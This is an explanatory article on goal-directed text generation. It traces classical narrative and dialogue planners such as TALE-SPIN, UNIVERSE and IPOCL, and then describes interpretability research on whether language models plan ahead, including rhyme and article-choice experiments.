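# Goal-directed text generation: whether language models can pursue a communicative or narrative aim, and how planning has been added to them

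## Goals, plans and next-token prediction

Goal-directed text generation is the automatic writing of text to bring about a chosen state. That state may be part of a story, such as the murderer being exposed by the last page. It may also be a property of the finished text, such as a line that ends on a rhyme, or a change in the reader, such as feeling suspense or agreeing to give to a charity. Computer scientists were building programs to do this by the 1980s. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since made fluent text easy to produce. They have also made the subject harder to think about, because they write by predicting one small piece of text after another, and nothing in that procedure refers to an ending.

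### How a language model writes

Language models generate text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, before training. It includes a special token that ends the text when the model generates it.

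Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" in the next round is 0.77. In practice, programs draw at random because always taking the most likely token produces generic, repetitive prose. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 before the conversion raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, while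 dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.27 and makes the four words almost equally likely.

The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it:

p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In the toy example, the chance of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *Large Language Models* (2026) derives this factorisation for any probability distribution over token sequences, whatever produced it. *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) notes that drawing tokens one by one therefore amounts to drawing a complete text from p. Such a distribution can favour texts that build towards a particular ending. Suppose half the stories in a library mention a stopped clock on page one, and every story that mentions the clock uses it to solve the crime. A program that matched the library's probabilities exactly would mention the clock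 on page one in half its stories, and would use it to solve the crime in all of those. Writing one token at a time therefore does not rule out any kind of text. This does not establish how closely a real model approximates the right probabilities, or by what internal means.

Those internal means are the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), interpretability researchers treat these activations, or hidden state, as the place where the computation of the next token is recorded. The computation at a later token can draw on activations at earlier ones, so information about a word could in principle be present in the network well before the word appears.

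Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. The first is next-token prediction on an enormous body of text. At each position the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. If the next word is "all", the penalty is 0.82 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.44 and 2.53 for a model that gave it 0.08. In this stage the model always predicts from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses. The second stage, instruction tuning, applies the same penalty to examples of instructions paired with good responses. In the third, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people preferred, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a score called the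 reward.

The reward function in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) takes the request and the entire response as input. Unlike the prediction loss at a single token, the reward can therefore depend on how the text ends.

Reinforcement learning is also the basis of modern reasoning models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. Such models write a chain of thought, a run of intermediate tokens that is not part of the answer, before the answer itself. Asked for a mystery, a model can first write notes on the culprit and the clues:

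p(notes, story | request) = p(notes | request) × p(story | request, notes)

It still predicts one token at a time. But every token of the story now depends on notes about the ending.

### Goals and plans

*What does it mean to be an agent?*, an article on agency in living things, defines a goal as the end state toward which a process is aimed, and adds that goal-directed systems compensate when something disturbs them. For text, a goal is a state that the text is meant to bring about in the story, the finished text, or the reader or listener.

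A plan is a representation of later content or steps that exists before the text is written and that the writer uses to write it. A summary made afterwards is therefore not a plan, and neither is an outline that the writer ignores. A plan can be explicit, consisting of text or symbols such as a chapter outline, or latent, existing only in a model's activations.

A good story must do more than reach a goal. Riedl and Young's *Narrative Planning* (2014) describes the classical planning problem as finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, given a set of possible actions and their effects. In their example, the human author wants the princess locked in the tower and the king dead. A planner can solve this in two steps, with the princess killing the king and then locking herself in. This plan is valid, but the story makes no sense because no character has a reason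 to act this way. In a better version, the princess and the knight fall in love, the king proposes, the princess refuses, the king locks her up and the knight kills him. The king never wants to die, although the author wants him dead. Riedl and Young conclude that a storytelling program must distinguish author goals, the outcome the storyteller wants, from character goals, which the characters appear to pursue.

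With language models, there are more goals to distinguish. When a woman asks a chatbot for a mystery, the user's goal might be to fill a train journey. The author goal might be to convict the widow and surprise the reader, whether or not the user asked for that. The widow, a character, wants to get away with the crime. The training process also has an objective, a lower penalty or a higher reward, which developers chose long before the user made her request.

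Whether the model has a goal of its own on top of these is disputed. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that a model's goal need not be to predict the next token just because developers trained it to do that. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, he points out, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The analogy undercuts the inference from training to goal, but it doesn't show what other goal a model might have. Biologists face a similar difficulty with cells and genes, and *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) distinguishes having a goal from acting as if one had it. Researchers can establish a good deal about whether a system acts as if it had a goal without settling whether it has one.

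### One voice, two stories

Here are the beginning and end of an invented detective story.

> Rain had been falling on Harbour Street since noon. Mrs Vane came in at six, hung her black coat over my chair and told me her husband was dead in the office upstairs. I lit a cigarette, watched the neon across the road blur on the wet glass, and thought about all the lies I'd been told in this city.
>
> […]
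>
> "It was his partner," I told her. "He left a confession." Outside, it was still raining.

And here is another.

> It had been raining on Harbour Street since noon. Mrs Vane came in at six, said she had walked from the ferry, and hung her black coat over my chair, where it left no mark on the wood. She told me her husband was dead in the office upstairs. I lit a cigarette.
>
> […]
>
> "You never walked from the ferry," I told her. "Your coat was dry. You were upstairs all afternoon."

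Both stories have the same voice, rain, cigarette and weary jokes, and a reader would immediately recognise the genre from either opening. But the ending of the dry-coat story uses a detail from near the start, and the rain, which is only atmosphere in the confession story, is evidence.

Critics have long treated this kind of connection as the test of a plot. In *The Philosophy of Composition* (1846), Edgar Allan Poe insisted that a writer must work a plot out to its dénouement before starting to write. He claimed to have written the climactic stanza of "The Raven" first, and said he would have weakened any earlier stanza that outdid it. This is backward planning, in which the writer chooses earlier parts to lead up to later ones. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the connection into a foreshadow, a trigger and a payoff. In *The Hound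 of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry's boots goes missing from his hotel (the foreshadow), the investigation uncovers the hound and the villain's need for a scent (the trigger), and the reader learns that the villain stole the boot to train the animal (the payoff). The trigger determines when the payoff comes, since a payoff that comes too early spoils the suspense.

### Four tests

Four tests separate text with a direction from text that merely keeps its style.

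Another test is whether the text changes when the goal does. Suppose the request makes the partner guilty instead of the widow and is otherwise the same. A directed story will drop the dry coat or turn it into a false lead, and will place something incriminating near the partner. The confession story fails this test because its opening would suit any culprit. The change has to go beyond vocabulary, because a request that contains the word "partner" will produce more sentences about partners whether or not they help set up the ending.

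One test is whether something before the ending makes the ending possible or intelligible. The dry coat clue meets this test, but a confession that nothing earlier prepares for does not. This test can't establish whether the clue or the solution came first, because a writer who noticed the dry coat only on the last page and built a solution from it would produce the same words as one who had put it there on purpose.

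The test of obstacles goes back to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it. The filings' path is fixed, whereas Romeo can change his path to reach the same end. A human co-writer could create a similar obstacle in the mystery by adding a sentence in which the caretaker remembers lending Mrs Vane a dry coat at the door, which makes the coat worthless as a clue. A directed continuation still convicts her on other evidence, perhaps that the ferry had stopped running in the storm. A continuation fails if it still treats the dry coat as evidence, or if it lets her go and convicts whoever is nearest.

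The final test is whether the text reaches the goal more often than similar text written without it. This requires comparing many stories of the same length and style from the same model, half of them written without the goal. If 30 in 100 noir stories written without the goal convict the widow, then 32 in 100 with it is almost no evidence that the goal had an effect. Even a high rate doesn't prove planning, since a program could write a thousand stories without the goal and keep those that happen to end correctly. This method can reach the goal, but it involves no planning in the writing of any one story.

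Text can be fluent and on topic without passing any of these tests. Fluency depends on how each sentence fits its neighbours, and staying on topic depends on how each sentence fits the subject. Neither requires any part of the text to depend on how it will end.

Yun and colleagues cut off plot summaries of books just before a known payoff and had six models continue them. A judge model gave a continuation 1 if it implied the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. With ordinary prompting, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, not far from the 0.5 that a neutral continuation would score. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since a different but equally good payoff could count as neutral, and the models were small.

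In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) compared a simulated gullible reader, who follows surface clues, with an expert reader, who knows everything knowable about how the storytelling model writes. They tracked whom each reader suspected after every paragraph. In 6 of 10 mysteries by Llama-3.3-70B, and 4 of 10 by GPT-4o, the expert's advantage was less than one paragraph's worth of correct guesses. Those stories had a crime, suspects and a solution, but almost nothing that a careful reader could use. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are better evidence that a model can write fluently without directing the story toward a goal than of how often this happens today.

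### Can a next-token predictor aim?

Sceptics can point to the sampling procedure. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) objects that it forces a model to commit at every step without first exploring several continuations. The model also cannot go back and change earlier text, as a novelist can when she dislikes her ending. Next-token training may also teach planning badly, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points to a path-finding puzzle that models trained this way struggle to solve.

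The opposing case starts from what the model has to predict. In a 2023 conversation transcribed in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective who is about to name the murderer on the last page of a novel. He argued that predicting the name well takes a fair amount of reasoning about the characters and the clues. That seems right, but all the clues are in by the last page, so the example shows inference from what has already happened. Aiming is about what has not happened yet, and the harder word to predict is on page one, where the story says whether Mrs Vane's coat is wet or dry.

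People wrote the training text, and many of them knew where they were going. A good prediction at the coat has to allow for that, which means averaging over the endings e that the author might have in mind:

p(next words | story so far) = Σₑ p(e | story so far) × p(next words | story so far, e)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the widow is guilty in 30% of stories that open this way, and that authors give her a dry coat in half of the stories where she is guilty but in only 2% of the rest. The right probability for the dry coat is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16%. If the draw makes the coat dry, the chance that the widow is guilty rises from 30% to about 91%, so luck may have given the story its direction.

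A model could arrive at the 16% by representing the possible endings and weighing them, or it could have picked up the figure from thousands of similar sentences without representing endings. Even weighing endings falls short of a plan in the full sense, which would be one ending, held in advance, that shapes the words leading up to it. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the difference with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which Dickens left unfinished at his death and many later writers completed. Dickens may have had one ending in mind, while a model of the story assigns probabilities to a range of endings.

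Testing whether a trained model holds a plan requires examining its activations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models can compute for later tokens when the task demands it, though sometimes only a few tokens ahead. For a model that wrote the dry-coat story, the test would be whether something in the network already favoured Mrs Vane's guilt when it produced the dry coat, or whether the model made her guilty later because it had already written that the coat was dry.

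## Planning systems before neural networks

From the 1970s onward, researchers built text generators with explicit goals. A programmer wrote each goal as a formula, and the program stored its plan as a data structure that anyone could print and read. But a person first had to describe by hand everything the program could talk about.

### Requests as planned actions

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people perform actions by speaking, such as requesting, warning, ordering and apologising. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, proposed that a program could plan these speech acts in the same way as physical ones. A planner represents an action as an operator, which lists the action's preconditions and effects. To leave a room, for example, a person must be in it, and the effect is that the person is outside. The effects of a speech act are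 changes in what the hearer believes about the speaker.

Their operator for a request has two main preconditions. The speaker must believe that the hearer can do the action, and that the hearer believes this too. The only effect is that the hearer believes the speaker wants the action done, because speakers cannot directly control what other people want. Another operator, CAUSE-TO-WANT, makes the hearer want to do the action if the hearer believes that the speaker wants it.

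Suppose that John is in a room and the program's goal is for him to be outside. The planner works backward from the goal:

1. John would be outside if he moved out of the room.
2. To move, John must be in the room and must want to move. He is in the room, but nothing in the program's model of John makes him want to leave it.
3. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make him want to leave, provided he believes that the program wants him to.
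4. A request would give him that belief. In the program's model, John can leave and believes that he can, so both preconditions of the request already hold.

The events then happen in the opposite order. The program makes the request, John comes to want to leave, and he leaves. If the model already had John wanting to leave, planning would end at step 2 and the program would make no request. The program could also achieve step 3 by informing John that it wants him to go.

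The weak point is CAUSE-TO-WANT, which Cohen and Perrault admit trivialises persuasion by assuming that people want to do whatever they learn somebody wants them to do. Their operator for convincing is just as simple. It would allow a program to lie to a hearer, learn that the hearer now believed the lie, and then adopt the belief itself on the hearer's authority. The theory also produces only a formula for a request and does not cover how to turn it into a sentence.

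### Explanations that can recover from failure

According to *Planning Text for Advisory Dialogues* (Moore and Paris, 1993), programs built on this approach planned texts of only one or two sentences. For longer texts, other researchers used schemata, which are fixed patterns such as naming an object's class, then its attributes, then an example. A schema produces a coherent paragraph, but it keeps no record of why each part is there. Moore and Paris argued that a program needs this record when a reader asks a question.

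Their text planner worked inside the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to a user's computer code. In their main example, it advises the user to replace the command SETQ with SETF. It then explains that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, whereas SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable", and defines that term. The planner stored a goal for each part of the text. The whole text was meant to make the user adopt the goal of replacing the command, and the comparison was meant to persuade the user. The planner included the definition because generalized variables were not on the program's list of concepts the user knew.

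Suppose the user then asks, "What is a generalized variable?" The program turns the question into the goal that the user should know this concept. It finds the same goal in its record of the previous answer, which means the definition must have failed. A recovery rule recommends examples in such cases, so the program offers two from its list of what the user already knows. A schema-based program would have used its definition pattern again and repeated the sentence the user had just failed to understand.

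The record has to contain goals as well as topics, because the same kind of sentence can serve several purposes. Moore and Paris imagine a program telling a user that the screwdriver is in the top drawer of the toolbox, but the user can't find it. If the program had recorded only that it was giving a location, it could try describing other circumstances, such as when somebody bought the screwdriver. If it had recorded that the user was supposed to identify the screwdriver, it could mention the yellow handle.

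Like Romeo climbing the wall, though on a modest scale, Moore and Paris's program took another route to its goal when one failed. It chose its next move by following written rules, whereas later dialogue systems often leave that choice to a trained dialogue policy. Users also had few ways to respond. A user who was not persuaded could not type an objection, but had to select the doubtful passage with a mouse and choose "Why?" from a menu.

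### A world full of goals

TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan wrote at Yale in the mid-1970s, generated fables about talking animals by simulating the world they lived in. *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (Dehn, 1981) describes how it modelled the characters' intentions, their social relations and physical causes. When Joe Bear is hungry, he tries to get food. If he believes Irving Bird is his friend, he can ask for a favour outright, but if they are less friendly, he feels obliged to offer something in return, such as a worm. In one story, Irving takes the worm and then refuses to tell Joe where the honey is. Joe threatens to hit him, Irving gives in, and Joe eats the honey.

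Each event in the program's stories follows from some character's goals, but none of those goals is to make a good story. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in *EP 5.2* that the program had three modes. In two of them the audience made decisions about the story world, and in the third the program fixed the facts of the world so that a particular story would result. A storyteller could therefore get a chosen story only by arranging the starting conditions to produce it.

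When the characters' goals or the facts of the world were badly chosen, TALE-SPIN's stories came out short and oddly structured. Meehan called these mis-spun tales. In *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2006), he recalls that he could not predict how a new rule would interact with all the others. A commenter on that page describes a mis-spun tale from a later re-implementation of the program, in which the police arrive at a family's house looking for hidden drugs. The program lets them beat a person for information, but the programmer had left out the precondition that they believe the person has it. Nobody in the family knows where the drugs are, so the police beat each of them in turn.

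A programmer could fix that story by adding the missing precondition. But the same commenter points out that such fixes would not give the stories an overall structure, because characters who each pursue their own goals usually produce only a record of problem-solving.

### Goals that no character has

Dehn objected that authors do not work the way TALE-SPIN does. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Princess Leia and Han Solo visit Lando. A viewer would say they went because they needed somewhere to hide while they repaired their ship, and Lando was an old friend of Solo's. Dehn suggests that the author sent them there to put Solo out of action for a while, so that Luke Skywalker could be the hero and later rescue him. On this account, the author invented Lando when the plot needed him. A simulator could have produced the visit only if its world had included Lando from the start, as an untrustworthy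 friend of Solo's, and the ship had happened to break down.

Dehn distinguishes author goals from character goals, which operate at different levels. An author can make a character lose without competing with that character, and may want the danger that frightens the character. Riedl and Young later built this distinction into a planner.

Dehn was developing a program called AUTHOR on this basis, and gave the example of a story about a shy man who takes a job as a door-to-door salesman. He cannot bring himself to knock on doors, so he sends out form letters instead, and succeeds. The author starts with this episode and builds the rest of the story around it. To make the story dramatic, the author makes the job more unpleasant and the solution less obvious. To make it plausible, the author must explain why a shy man would take such a job, so his mother falls seriously ill and needs expensive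 care. He now needs work more urgently and starts answering job advertisements by post, which foreshadows the form letters. This is backward planning, but the goals also change during the process. Dehn thought that an author must be ready to drop the current goal for a better one, which an ordinary planner never does. AUTHOR was unfinished at the time, so the example illustrates the theory but does not show that a program could do this.

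Michael Lebowitz's UNIVERSE was a working program with author goals. *Story Telling and Generalization* (Lebowitz, 1985) addresses the extended plots of melodrama, using the soap opera *Days of Our Lives* as the program's model. One of the program's main goals was "churning" two lovers, which meant putting a new obstacle between them each time they overcame the last. Lebowitz acknowledged that this goal makes no sense from the point of view of the lovers, who want to be together, but it serves the author's aim of continuing the story.

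Wardrip-Fruin (2006), in *Lebowitz's Universe, part 2*, reproduces a run of Universe that starts with two author goals, to churn Liz and Neil and to get Neil together with Renee. For the first, the program chooses a forced marriage over a lovers' quarrel or trouble at work. Stephano threatens Liz, and Renee seduces Neil, which also achieves the second goal. Alex then tries to kill Stephano, and Liz divorces Tony, whom she had been forced to marry. Finally, the program tries to reunite Liz and Neil but finds no acceptable plan.

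UNIVERSE preferred plot fragments that served several active goals at once, so its storylines became entangled like those of a soap opera. It also checked that events fit the characters' personalities and plans. But because a serial does not end, UNIVERSE never had to bring a whole plot to a conclusion.

### Making characters want what the plot needs

Riedl and Young designed their planner, IPOCL, to produce stories that reach a chosen ending through actions the characters have reasons to take. A human author gives it an initial state, a goal state for the end of the story, a list of characters and a set of possible actions. The planner works backward from the ending, as Cohen and Perrault's does. When one step makes true a condition that a later step needs, the planner records a causal link between them. If another step could undo that condition before the later step, the planner changes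 the order or tries a different plan.

So far this is conventional planning, which produced the plan in section one where the princess kills the king and locks herself in the tower. IPOCL adds a structure called a frame of commitment. Each frame specifies a character, a goal, and the steps the character takes toward that goal, the last of which achieves it. An earlier event or a fact in the initial state must give the character a reason to adopt the goal. Every action must belong to a frame, except accidents and other events that need no intention. The planner rejects any plan that breaks this rule, even if it leads to the right ending.

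Riedl and Young demonstrate this with a story that must end with a corrupt President:

1. The planner finds an action that corrupts the President, a bribe from the Villain.
2. It looks for a motive among the effects of the bribe, and chooses the Villain's control over the President. The initial state already makes it reasonable for the Villain to want this.
3. The Villain needs money for the bribe, so the planner has the Hero hand some over.
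4. The Hero needs a reason to do that, so the planner adds an earlier scene in which the Villain coerces him.
5. The coercion needs a reason too. It helps the Villain to get the money, so the planner can count it as part of his scheme to control the President.

The author wants the President to be corrupt, the Villain wants power over him, and one bribe achieves both goals. The planner chooses the bribe before the motive for it, although the motive comes first in the finished story. Dehn's author similarly invents Lando when he becomes necessary to the plot.

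Riedl and Young tested whether readers notice the difference. They gave IPOCL and a conventional planner the same story world, loosely based on *Aladdin*, and the same ending, in which Jafar and Jasmine are married and the genie is dead. In the conventional planner's story, Aladdin kills a dragon, takes its magic lamp and gives it to Jafar for no stated reason. In IPOCL's story, Jafar has fallen in love with Jasmine and orders Aladdin, who is loyal to him, to fetch the lamp.

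Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the two stories and rated possible answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). QUEST, a psychological model of question answering, had already been used to classify the answers as good or poor based on the structure of each story. If a story makes its characters' reasons clear, readers' ratings should match these classifications.

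| | Mean rating of answers QUEST called good | Mean rating of answers QUEST called poor |
|---|---|---|
| IPOCL story | 3.20 | 1.19 |
| Conventional planner's story | 2.99 | 1.30 |

Both differences were in the predicted direction. The one for poor answers was statistically significant, while the one for good answers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p < 0.0585). Riedl and Young call the evidence strong, but the effects are small and they tested only one story from each planner. The IPOCL story was also longer, and its text stated some intentions explicitly, such as that Aladdin wants Jafar to have the lamp. Readers may have understood Aladdin from these statements rather than from the plot. Riedl and Young doubt this, arguing that people are good at inferring intentions, but they did not test it or ask whether readers enjoyed the stories.

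IPOCL is also limited in the stories it can generate. Each frame of commitment must end in success, so every character who pursues a goal achieves it. A hero therefore cannot foil a villain's scheme, and can at best succeed after the villain does.

### What the planners guaranteed, and what it cost

A finished IPOCL plan is guaranteed to reach its goal state, whereas a story sampled from a language model is not. Readers can also see why an event is in the story by following the plan's links from that event to what it makes possible. But the guarantee holds only in the world the programmer described, where a request makes John want to leave even though a real person might choose to stay.

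Describing even a small world took a lot of work. Moore and Paris's planner used more than 150 hand-written operators to answer ten types of question. UNIVERSE had 65 plot fragments. To plan the story of Mrs Vane and her dry coat, a programmer would have to define ferries, rain, coats and alibis, and specify that walking in the rain makes a coat wet. Few of these definitions could be reused in a story about a shy salesman.

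Adding knowledge also gave the planner more possibilities to search. IPOCL's first decision in the *Aladdin* story, how to get Jafar and Jasmine married, had 98 options. The planner generated about 1.86 million partial plans and took 12.3 hours, 11.6 of which it spent reclaiming memory. Even that result depended on a hand-written scoring rule that steered the planner away from motives Riedl and Young thought unreasonable, such as Jafar wanting Jasmine dead. With only a general-purpose rule, it ran out of memory before finding a story.

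These planning systems produced their prose last, and it reads like an afterthought. TALE-SPIN passed its events to a program called Mumble, which Meehan designed mainly to fit into the memory that TALE-SPIN left free, according to the Electronic Literature Organization. IPOCL used templates to turn its plots into English such as "Aladdin slays the dragon. The dragon is dead." The second sentence states an effect of the action in the first, which the planner must track but the reader already knows. Language models, by contrast, write fluent prose on almost any subject but can't guarantee how a story will end. Neural systems that write an outline before the story are an attempt to combine fluent prose with control over the ending.

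## Plans inside a model's activations

Unlike a hand-built planner, a language model that writes a story without first making notes produces no readable plan. Researchers have to look for any plan in the model's activations. They have done this with models trained in the ordinary way, mostly on tasks where it is easy to say what the plan would be, such as writing a line that has to rhyme.

### Reading later text from activations

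One method is probing. Researchers run a model on many texts, save its activations at some point in each, and train a second, usually much simpler program, called a probe, to predict from those activations what the model writes later. If the probe predicts better than chance, the activations contain information about the later text.

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried this with whole paragraphs. They used a small model, the 3-billion-parameter (3B) version of Llama 3.2. They saved its activations at the break between two paragraphs, before the first word of the new one, and decoded them in two ways. In one, they copied the activations into a fresh run of the same model, with no other text, and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear formula to turn the activations into a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which another program turned into prose.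 They scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote.

| What the guess was based on | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations decoded by the linear formula | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break were therefore about as informative as the next five tokens. They were more informative about the subject than about the details. The linear formula produced a paragraph in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but matched details with some supporting facts only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the copied activations.

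Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the activations at the end of the request. The recovered outlines were often on the right subject, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline. Since the requests named the topics to cover, a match in subject may reflect the request rather than a plan. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, they examined texts that changed topic between paragraphs, such as from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture. Text decoded from the tokens before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, which rose to 0.48 at the break. They describe the model as relatively myopic, since it seems to represent a paragraph only when it is about to write it.

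How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measured this without a probe, in small models trained for the purpose. Its method compresses the activations for the prompt into a code A, and those that determine a later token into a code B, and then calculates their mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. In an artificial grammar, where each token depends mainly on its neighbours, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. It stayed high in a puzzle that required finding a route through a network from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the short version of the puzzle, it was higher for the second stop on the route than for the first, as one would expect if the model worked out the route backward from the goal.

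Each puzzle also had two correct routes and a decoy. On short puzzles, the model's activations on the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it did not take as with the decoy, but on long puzzles they shared only 1.45 times as much. This fits a model that weighs alternatives before choosing, but a model that had only worked out which stops lie on some valid route would produce the same pattern.

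In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from language models' activations on general text. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word far better than chance, although that word came eight tokens later on average.

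### Information a model holds but does not use

Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning at a given scale if later content of that scale can be decoded from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this definition is too broad. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could decode many of its future tokens, but counting in twos requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

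Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why the activations contain this information, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that is useful only for later ones. It would be pre-caching if, in a mystery story, the activations in a sentence about the weather already specified the murderer, whose name makes no difference to that sentence. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps to predict the present token also happens to help later. For example, a model in the middle of a sentence about a storm at sea needs information about the storm to choose its next word, and the same information will help it to predict "waves" ten words later.

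The distinction does not settle whether a model plans, though pre-caching sounds more like planning. When an author gives Mrs Vane a dry coat because she is guilty, her guilt affects the present sentence as well as the ending. Backward planning always uses information about the ending in the present too, so looking only for information that is useless now would miss it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the plans found by probing affect what a model writes. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose. On Llama-3 8B, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another story, whose continuation had a different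 animal. If these activations held the choice of animal, the new sentence should have featured the other story's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model, and in most cases the animal did not change.

The model might have spread the choice over several tokens, so replacing the activations at one of them would not be enough. But the sentences showed little preparation. In one, a "small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and that description could fit almost any animal.

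### Changing a plan to see what happens

A better test is to change the suspected plan and see whether the text changes with it. Hanna and Ameisen require a latent plan to have two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would have come next whatever the capital was, so the sentence doesn't show backward planning.

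An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Find a candidate for the plan at a point before the planned word.
2. Change it, leaving the text so far as it was.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether it now writes a different word at the planned place. This tests forward planning.
4. Check whether the words in between lead up to the new word. This tests backward planning.

One of several ways to carry out step 2 uses features, each of which should ideally respond to one concept, such as rabbits. A single number in the activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers train an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to re-express part of the model's computation as a long list of features, almost all of which are zero at any moment. Researchers can then suppress a concept by setting its feature to zero or a negative value, or inject the concept by raising the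 feature's value.

Steering needs no transcoder. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", researchers average the activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with each, and add the difference to the activations h of a new line:

h′ = h + m × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

The multiplier m controls the strength, and is typically about 1.5.

Activation patching is an even more direct method. Researchers run the model on two prompts, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copy the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run.

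If suppressing a representation changes the text, the model was using it. A change after injecting one shows only that the model can use such a representation, because it might never have produced it unaided.

### A starving rabbit

The best-known experiment of this kind studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that both rhymed and made sense.

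The "rabbit" feature also affected the middle of the line by promoting features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote about hunger as "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. Suppressing the feature therefore changed both the last word and the words leading to it, as the two conditions require. When they repeated the experiment at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", only intervening at the line break affected the last word.

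To test this more widely, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about boxes of books, the "rabbit" injection produced stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where the verbs lead up to the animal. After a line about a bot named Claude, the "green" injection produced a bot "who tried to be helpful and green", although nothing earlier in the line leads up to "green". Both count as successes because the 70% includes any line that ends with the injected word. Neither line rhymes with the one before it, so the injection also overrode the aim of rhyming.

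Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their transcoder missed some plans. Across all the tasks in their study, the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Few outsiders could check the result because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters, so later studies turned to open models.

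### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family of open models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They began with a very small plan, choosing "a" or "an" to fit a noun that comes later. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write the article first, and "an" is correct only if the next word starts with a vowel sound.

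Since "a" is much more common in English, the "an" cases are the informative ones. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". Above 1.7B, accuracy rose with size, and the 14B model was right on more than 80% of the "an" cases. A similar task asked how many animals were left after some wandered off. Small models could do the subtraction but wrote that there "are 1 dog", so they got the number right but didn't choose the verb to fit the number that followed.

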